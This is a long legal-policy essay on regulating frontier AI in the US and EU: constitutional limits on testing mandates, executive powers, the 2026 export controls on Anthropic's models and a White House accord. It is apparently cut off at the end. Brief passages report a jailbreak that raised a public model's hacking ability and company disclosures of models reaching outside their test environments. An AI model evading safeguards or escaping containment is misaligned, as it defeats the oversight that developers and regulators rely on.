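The best-known case about code began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export license. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but it later withdrew the opinion, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write, but not a model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn each other's ideas. This distinction helps defend the testing duty against a First Amendment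 challenge, because a company releases a model by publishing its weights or letting customers use it, and neither requires the company to explain an idea.

Lawyers disagree more about the text that models produce. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a chatbot writes something, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no rights, and the developer has built a system that can write almost anything, so its outputs don't express the developer's opinions. If Salib is right, Congress can regulate dangerous outputs much as it regulates other dangerous products.

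The main counterargument is that the First Amendment also protects listeners. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its foreign authors may have no constitutional rights. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect text that a person creates with an AI model, since the model amplifies that person's speech, but not to treat the model as a speaker. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. She said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's outputs were speech.

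A careful drafter would assume the First Amendment applies, because a law that survives on that assumption will also survive if Salib is right. If the law does not target a message, the government needs only to show that it substantially serves an important interest, which is easy when the interest is preventing mass deaths. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the code was partly expressive but held that the ban was aimed at what the program did. A test of whether a model can escape its developer's control or break into a power company's computers is likewise aimed at what the model can do.

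A test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen is harder to defend, because the danger lies in the content of the text. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching designated terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. If Congress can ban that teaching on these grounds, it can presumably restrict a model that explains how to make biological weapons. The comparison is weaker for loss of control, which judges may find too speculative.

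Licensing raises a further objection because it stops speech before anyone hears it. Unless the law is neutral about content, courts allow this kind of prior restraint only with safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, an appeal to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. The testing duty conflicts with the last of these because it forbids a release until a tester finds the model acceptable. To guard against this objection, Congress could give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to license a model or show a court why it is dangerous. But a developer could then release a model when the evidence was unclear, as it often will be with AI. Congress might reasonably accept that risk for tests that depend on what a model writes, and keep the stricter rule for tests of what it does.

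### Classifying AI research

A law that kept AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher give the example of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. A similar AI law would let officials stop researchers from publishing a discovery that made dangerous models easier to build.

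Scientific papers are speech, and the Supreme Court almost never lets the government stop a publication. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to prevent the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost, and courts now read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The government has met something like this standard once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

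The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known by 1979, but no AI system has caused comparable destruction, and a new training method could have many harmless uses. Mark and Scher admit that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones," and advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans on research. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain. Someone who learned how to build a bomb would still need uranium or plutonium, while someone who read about a better algorithm might need only computers. Physicists working on fission before the Manhattan Project voluntarily withheld some of their results. Voluntary secrecy raises no constitutional problem, but it depends on everyone's cooperation.

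### What the agency owes a developer it refuses

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and companies count as persons for this purpose. A developer that loses a license can therefore usually demand notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. How much process it gets depends on what it stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and the government's interest in acting quickly.

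A developer that has never had a license is in a weaker position. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because he had hoped for another year but had no legal claim to one. An AI developer might likewise have no property right in a license it hoped to get. But if the statute requires the agency to license every model that passes the test, a developer whose model has passed has a strong claim to a license. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when the entitlement begins and to let licenses expire unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a permanent right to offer a model.

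In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food on this basis in 1908. An agency that discovered that a licensed model was helping someone build a weapon could probably suspend the license the same day, as long as it gave the company a prompt hearing afterward.

These protections matter more after *Slaughter*, because a president could press the agency to punish a company for political reasons. The company could also invoke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbors for 15 feet. An agency that refuses one developer more often than the others should record its reasons.

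### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits for money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and securities fraud resembles the fraud claims that juries have long decided.

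The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies impose fines without a jury trial when Congress created an entirely new type of offense. An AI agency could argue that releasing a model without a certificate is such an offense, since no English or American jury ever tried anyone for it. But relying on this argument would be risky, because in *Jarkesy* the Court treated the fine's punitive purpose as the most important factor.

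A Supreme Court decision from June 2026 provides a safer design. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay $57 million for mishandling its customers' location data. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1 because the order did not bind the company. If AT&T had refused to pay, the Justice Department would have had to sue and prove the whole case to a jury. An AI statute could copy this arrangement, as long as the company owed no interest or extra penalty for waiting and the agency did not hold the unpaid fine against it.

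This makes fines slow, and it lets the Justice Department quietly drop a case that the president dislikes. Congress could authorize the agency to sue on its own, although the president could still fire the agency's head. The delay is tolerable for the testing duty, because a fine only punishes a release that has already happened. To prevent a release, the agency would ask a judge for an injunction, which does not normally require a jury.

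### Private testers

The testing duty, like the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, relies on independent organizations, and the Constitution restricts how much government power Congress can give them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, because it gave them power over competitors whose interests were often opposed to theirs. In 1940, the Court upheld a new coal law that let private producers propose prices but required a government agency to approve, change or reject them.

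*Consumers' Research* confirmed that the second arrangement is lawful. A private nonprofit calculates the figures for the telephone fund, but it is subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget, can revise its numbers and makes the final decision.

The testing duty is therefore risky if a private tester's certificate alone decides whether a developer may release a model. It would be safer for the tester to report to the agency, which would set the standard and issue the license. A developer could then ask the agency to overrule a mistaken or biased tester. Congress should also avoid giving binding force to standards written by a committee of the leading laboratories, since a smaller competitor would have a complaint much like the one in *Carter Coal*. Private testing itself is ordinary. The Labor Department, for example, recognizes private laboratories that certify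 electrical equipment for workplaces.

The drawback of giving the agency control over a tester is that the president then controls the tester indirectly. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to publish each tester's report before deciding whether to license a model. Officials could still license a model that had failed, but they would have to explain the decision publicly, and perhaps to a judge.

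### State laws and interstate commerce

The limits on federal delegation and on independent agencies do not apply to the states. California could create an AI regulator whom the president cannot fire, subject to its own constitution. But a state law must still respect freedom of speech and due process, and unlike a federal law, it can be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on this ground, among others.

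States may almost never discriminate against out-of-state businesses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't appear to do so, since they apply to large developers wherever they are based. A law that accepted only testers located in the state would raise a constitutional problem.

Developers could object more strongly to a state law's effect on the rest of the country. If California forbade the release of an untested model, a company could in theory release it in the other 49 states, but this may be impractical for a product on the internet, particularly if the company publishes the weights. California's rule would then in effect apply in every state. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere.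 Farmers in Iowa and other states objected that they would have to rebuild their barns. The Court upheld the law and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

That decision makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act difficult to challenge, but a court can still strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and the justices in the pork case disagreed about how to apply this test. A state testing duty would be a heavier burden than the light one of publishing a safety framework, and developers would have a considerably stronger case if several states demanded different tests of the same model. States can reduce the risk of their laws being struck down on this ground by limiting them to models offered to their own residents and by accepting one another's test results. Congress can remove the risk by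 authorizing state laws that would otherwise obstruct commerce. A federal floor that expressly preserved stronger state rules would probably do this.

### The European tests

In the European Union, a developer would first ask whether the EU had the power to pass the law. The EU can legislate only where the treaties allow it to, and no treaty article deals with AI or with catastrophes in general. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonize national rules so that companies can trade across the single market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because it exceeded that power. Much of the ban did nothing to help trade, whatever its benefits for health. A European testing duty would be easier to defend as a single rule replacing 27 national ones than as a measure against terrorism, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

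Delegation is less contentious in the EU because the treaties expressly allow it for the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for the Commission to change its thresholds. An American agency would need similar wording in its statute to be as secure against legal challenge.

The law must also be proportionate, meaning that it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. This test is especially important when a law limits rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects life, but it also protects property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so a developer can invoke Charter rights to challenge a safety law. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian judge could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic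 for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense, partly because this would violate the provider's freedom to conduct its business.

But business freedom is one of the weaker Charter rights, and the Court has accepted many limits on it in the public interest. A developer would therefore do better to challenge the breadth or cost of a testing duty than testing itself. Requiring a license for every small model would be vulnerable to challenge, because a lighter rule would prevent nearly as much harm. A testing duty limited to the few most capable models, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would probably survive.

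## How much can the executive do without new legislation?

None of the federal bills that would require testing before release had passed by December 2026, and any that does pass will probably face years of litigation. A president can act sooner under the Constitution or an existing statute. Between 2023 and 2026, Joe Biden and Donald Trump tried most of the powers that might apply to frontier models. Their orders on AI safety compelled fairly little, but in June 2026 an export law took two models off the market in a day.

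### Where the president's power comes from

The Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces and a leading role in foreign affairs, but no general power to make rules for private companies. Courts still use *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) to decide where the president's power ends. When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, Harry Truman issued an executive order to take control of the mills. According to the National Constitution Center, the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority.

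Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion became the most influential part of the case, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer is uncertain.
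3. If the action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb."

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman had not followed them.

If a president ordered developers to obtain an independent test before every release without citing a statute, the order would fall into Jackson's second category, because Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. The president's lawyers could quote Jackson's remark, reprinted by Teaching American History, that inaction by Congress may "enable, if not invite" the president to act. But Truman lost even though he could point to a war and an immediate strike, and a president worried about a future catastrophe could point to less. A court would probably call the order lawmaking. The president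 therefore needs either an existing statute that can plausibly support the testing duty or the developers' consent.

| Lever | Legal basis | Could it stop an unwilling developer from releasing an untested model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting orders | Defense Production Act (1950) | No, it mainly yields information |
| Procurement | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act (1949) | No, the developer can give up the contract |
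| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Often in practice, on disputed legal grounds |
| Voluntary agreements | None needed | No |

### Reporting orders and Executive Order 14110

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Biden used the second power in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, which told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models with serious potential for misuse. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on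 biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Running at its full theoretical speed, a cluster just large enough to be reported would have needed about 12 days to train a model at the general threshold.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and how their models did in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model cause harm. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. But the order did not require them to hire an outside tester or to wait for a government response before releasing a model, even if they had reported an alarming result.

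Biden could not easily have gone further under this statute. Congress gave the president the power to ask questions, and anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A bolder president might use the act's other power to place a compulsory order for early access to a model. That would give government testers access, but it would not easily keep the model from everyone else. The act forbids using such orders to control the general distribution of a material unless it is scarce and critical, and software hardly fits that description because anyone with a copy can duplicate it.

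Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 revoked actions and gives no specific reason for revoking it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because an agency has to go through a new rulemaking to repeal one, while a president can cancel an order with a signature.

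### Procurement, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 1949 procurement act lets the president set purchasing policies that make government buying more economical and efficient. Judges have sometimes upheld policies only loosely connected to that purpose. In 1979 a federal appeals court let Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his supposedly voluntary limits on wages and prices. But in 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts blocked Biden's requirement that contractors have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19.

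A president could use the same act to refuse to buy from any developer that releases a frontier model without an independent test. This policy would be easier to defend than the vaccine rule if it covered only the models the government buys, and harder if it covered everything the company sells. Either way, a developer could refuse the test and give up its federal sales. The 2021 proposal for a right to protection expressed doubt that a company expecting enormous wealth from AI would change its plans to keep a federal contract.

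Purchasing rules affect how companies build the versions of their models that they sell to the government. An order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that developers will have to adjust the guardrails on those models. A president can also use purchasing rules to ask for fewer guardrails.

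In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give way in a contract dispute, as Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* recounts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose," while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work. Other parts of the government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), kept working with the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

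The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about the contract itself. Elected officials answer for what the military does, and a supplier doesn't, so the government may prefer a supplier that leaves such decisions to Congress and the courts. But it could have bought from another supplier. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk threatened the company's other government business and misapplied the label. The military's procurement statute on supply chain risk concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly refused to agree to certain uses.

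Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The litigation was still going on that summer. Such a ruling restricts how openly a government can punish a developer for its safety limits, but it does little to stop an agency from quietly letting a contract expire and picking a more accommodating supplier. Every other developer that sells to the military could also see what had happened to Anthropic.

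### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks more promising at first because it lets a president prohibit transactions outright. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The powers apply to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Biden used the act in Executive Order 14110 to propose that American cloud companies report foreigners who rent computers to train large models. Trump's revocation of the order did not end the emergency that Barack Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015, so a later president could revive the proposal without declaring a new emergency.

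Trump tested the limits of IEEPA in 2025 when he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and imposed duties of at least 10 percent on nearly all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The majority noted that the act uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do to imports and exports, including "investigate," "regulate" and "prohibit," and that none of them refers to raising revenue. It also noted that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits.

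Part of this reasoning would help a president who wanted to control AI. The act's list of verbs includes prohibiting but not imposing tariffs, and the act lets the president work through "licenses." A rule barring American companies from selling a frontier model to foreign customers unless it had been tested and licensed would be fairly close to the text. A release to Americans would be harder to control under the act. The majority read the verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and restricting a model that a California company offers to customers in Ohio would do neither. Lawyers might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in the model, but on that reading the act would cover a large part of the American economy.

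The threat must also be foreign, so Chinese hackers using an American model would qualify more easily than a model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco.

Three of the six justices in the majority added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. That part of the opinion is not binding because the other three did not join it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. A president who used IEEPA to license AI would have to persuade at least some of those six justices, and neither group of three seemed willing to read large new powers into general statutory language.

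Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the act. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump from banning the video app TikTok, and a developer would surely claim it for a chatbot's output.

### The abandoned draft and the June 2026 order

The executive needs no special authority to run voluntary testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, checks developers' models for risks involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this testing began under Biden. It outlasted Executive Order 14110, probably because it required so little of anyone.

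In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an unusual ability to exploit software flaws, the White House prepared an order to extend the arrangement. It invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow the United States down. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

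Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped to persuade the White House. But Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after Trump made his decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order, so the industry was not united.

Trump signed a version of the leaked draft on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models is almost identical to the draft's, except that the government may have a model for up to 30 days, instead of 90, before the developer gives it to "trusted partners," who receive it before the public does. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities.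 A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the program.

Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless sees "significant institutional architecture" in the order. That seems fair, because an agency that has built a benchmark and hired testers could run a compulsory program much sooner than one starting from nothing. The public could not easily judge the program, though. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others were still asking Trump to publish the framework his officials had drawn up under the order.

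### Ten days later: export controls

The disclaimer in section 3(c) applied only to that section. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models.

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department often notifies a company of a license requirement privately, through an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of the letter to Anthropic was unprecedented. It covered every foreign national, including Anthropic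 employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both affected models for everybody.

The reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a method the government believed could make Fable, the public version, as capable at hacking as Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

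Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the June 12 order part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos again. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and in return Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future model releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. He said the previous two weeks had been spent working to "analyze and approve" Fable.

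For 18 days, one American developer was under something close to the testing duty, because it could not sell its model until officials were satisfied. Unlike the testing duty, this check came after the model's release, the government did the examining, and nobody had published a standard for passing.

It is doubtful that the statute allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. "Technology" in the export laws means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's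 sponsors think the department lacks it now. The letter also restricted people everywhere under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Few other arguments are available, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. Once Lutnick had lifted the controls, a judge had little left to cancel, so courts may not test the department's legal theory until the department uses it again.

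A president who wanted the testing duty without Congress would probably start with export controls. The Commerce Department could put frontier models on its public control list and license only those that had passed an independent test. Nearly every large developer has foreign customers and engineers, so refusing the test would be very expensive. A developer could still avoid it by limiting a model to verified Americans. It might also avoid the test by publishing the weights, since the export regulations generally exempt published software, and this is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Export controls would also do little about a model that escapes control before anyone exports it.

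The controls also affected companies that had not received a letter. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Compliance was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government impose controls on a competitor.

### The White House accord

By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments. The White House responded with a promise instead of an order. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the commitments fit on a single page. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

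- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The third layer resembles the testing duty, but its auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended," according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls that work as it intended could therefore get a clean report. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it does not make a release depend on the result. Trump called the accord morally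 binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord's deadlines came out on December 3. CNA reports that by December 31 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but what outsiders learn about the auditor's findings will depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

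The accord still has some value. It commits fiercely competing developers to the same basic structure and, unlike the June order, covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. An executive who signed beside the president would be embarrassed to withdraw, but that is a weak restraint on a company that believes its rivals are about to overtake it.

### Can an executive order displace state law?

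Trump has also tried to use executive power to remove AI rules. In December 2025 he signed an order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), protects innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. Through the order, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and asked two federal commissions to consider national policies that would override state rules.

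The order did not cancel any state law, and it could not have. The Constitution ranks itself, federal laws and treaties above state law. An executive order ranks above state law only if a statute gives the president or an agency the power to displace state rules. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, and George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused. The justices used Jackson's categories, found that Congress had not given Bush the power to require this, and let Texas apply its own procedural law.

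The methods in the December order are all limited by the lack of a federal statute to support them. The Justice Department can sue California, but it must show that SB 53 conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and the Supreme Court's decision in the California pork case makes the interstate commerce argument difficult. A commission can preempt state law only within the field that Congress assigned to it, and Congress has not assigned the safety of frontier models to any agency. The president also cannot set his own conditions for federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold money from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized that condition.

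The White House seems to recognize the limit, because its national policy framework for AI, listed in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), asks Congress to preempt state AI laws. Congress has not enacted the proposal. A year after the December order, SB 53 was still in force and New York's RAISE Act was about to take effect. The order may still discourage legislators in smaller states, which have more to fear from a federal lawsuit or the loss of broadband funds.

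### Speed, secrecy and the telephone

The executive can act faster than Congress. Anthropic took its models offline the day Lutnick sent his letter, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still not law in December. If a model turns out to be helping someone attack the power grid, only the executive can respond in time. The NSA and CAISI also already employ people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, though there may be too few of them. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months, so a long review period would have meant examining several at once.

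Some secrecy is useful, because publishing the questions in a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But keeping the questions secret does not require keeping the rules secret. Because the June 12 letter was private, other companies could not tell which weaknesses might lead to the same treatment. Just Security wrote that one-off directives leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

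Executive action is easy to reverse, which helps when officials are unsure whether a measure is right. If the Anthropic controls were a mistake, they lasted 18 days, and Congress would have taken far longer to repeal a bad law. But easy reversal is a serious defect for a standing duty to test every frontier model. Testers have to hire specialists and build equipment years ahead, and they have little reason to do so if the duty might end when the next president takes office.

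Lobbying is a problem for every instrument, but a lobbyist trying to stop a statute usually has to persuade dozens of legislators, some of whom will have to vote in public. The May draft needed only the president's signature. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the White House had no reliable process for weighing Sacks's worries against those of the officials who had spent weeks negotiating the text, or of the more than 60 conservative figures who had just asked Trump for mandatory tests. They don't claim that Sacks's worries were foolish, and they accept that a voluntary system can become a template for a compulsory one.

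The June controls raise a more basic worry about leaving so much to a few officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). A few months before the controls, the same administration had blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its safety limits. It then punished the company because its safeguards were too easy to bypass. Both decisions might have been sincere, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could check whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

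The power to approve a model also became a power to choose who could buy it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers," according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked that this be done through a "statutory process," which only Congress can create, and that the process be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

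## How can the three instruments be compared and combined?

The "statutory process" that Anthropic requested would combine statute and executive action, because officials would decide whether to block a model under rules that Congress had written. Most serious proposals now mix instruments in some way. A right takes years to enforce, a bill can stall in committee, and the next president can cancel an executive order.

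### Six measures

| Measure | Fundamental right | Statute | Executive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | *Urgenda*: lawsuit November 2013, final judgment December 2019. *Juliana*: lawsuit August 2015, over in March 2025 without a trial | EU AI Act: proposal April 2021, in force August 2024, enforcement powers over frontier models August 2026. SB 53: introduced January 2025, in effect January 2026 | Executive Order 14110: signed October 2023, reporting duty due by January 2024 |
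| Survival after a change of government | *Urgenda*: the first court order (June 2015) outlasted a change of coalition in October 2017. *Juliana*: no order to survive | EU AI Act: still in force after the 2024 European elections. SB 53: first new governor due in January 2027 | Executive Order 14110: revoked January 20, 2025, the next president's first day |
| Reach over private developers | Usually indirect, through the state | Direct | Direct only under an older statute or a contract |
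| Who can enforce | Anyone with standing | Whomever the legislature names | The executive itself |
| Democratic authority | High if voters or supermajorities adopt the right, lower if judges infer it | High, since elected members vote in public | Mixed, since the president is elected but may act in private |
| Ease of correcting mistakes | Hard: an amendment or a new ruling | Moderate: a new law, or an agency rule if the law allows it | Easy: a signature |

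The dates suggest that the executive is fastest and that statutes last longer than orders. Five cases can't prove this, because they are well-known examples rather than a sample, and two of them concern climate change. By December 2026 the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

Other examples don't fit the pattern. Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against job discrimination by federal contractors lasted almost 60 years, under presidents of both parties, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Colorado passed a statute in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original, signed the weaker version on May 14, 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State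 AI* (2026). Amendments also vary in how easily they are adopted. The states ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, about three months after Congress proposed it in 1971, while the Equal Rights Amendment, proposed a year later, is still not in the Constitution.

The cases show that a court can make a government cut emissions and that a president can end a predecessor's AI policy almost immediately. They give little reason to expect that a court would make a government act on AI risk, where the scientific evidence is more disputed. Whether a policy survives probably depends mostly on whether the next government wants it, and its legal form determines how hard it is for opponents to remove.

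### A right that obliges the legislature to act

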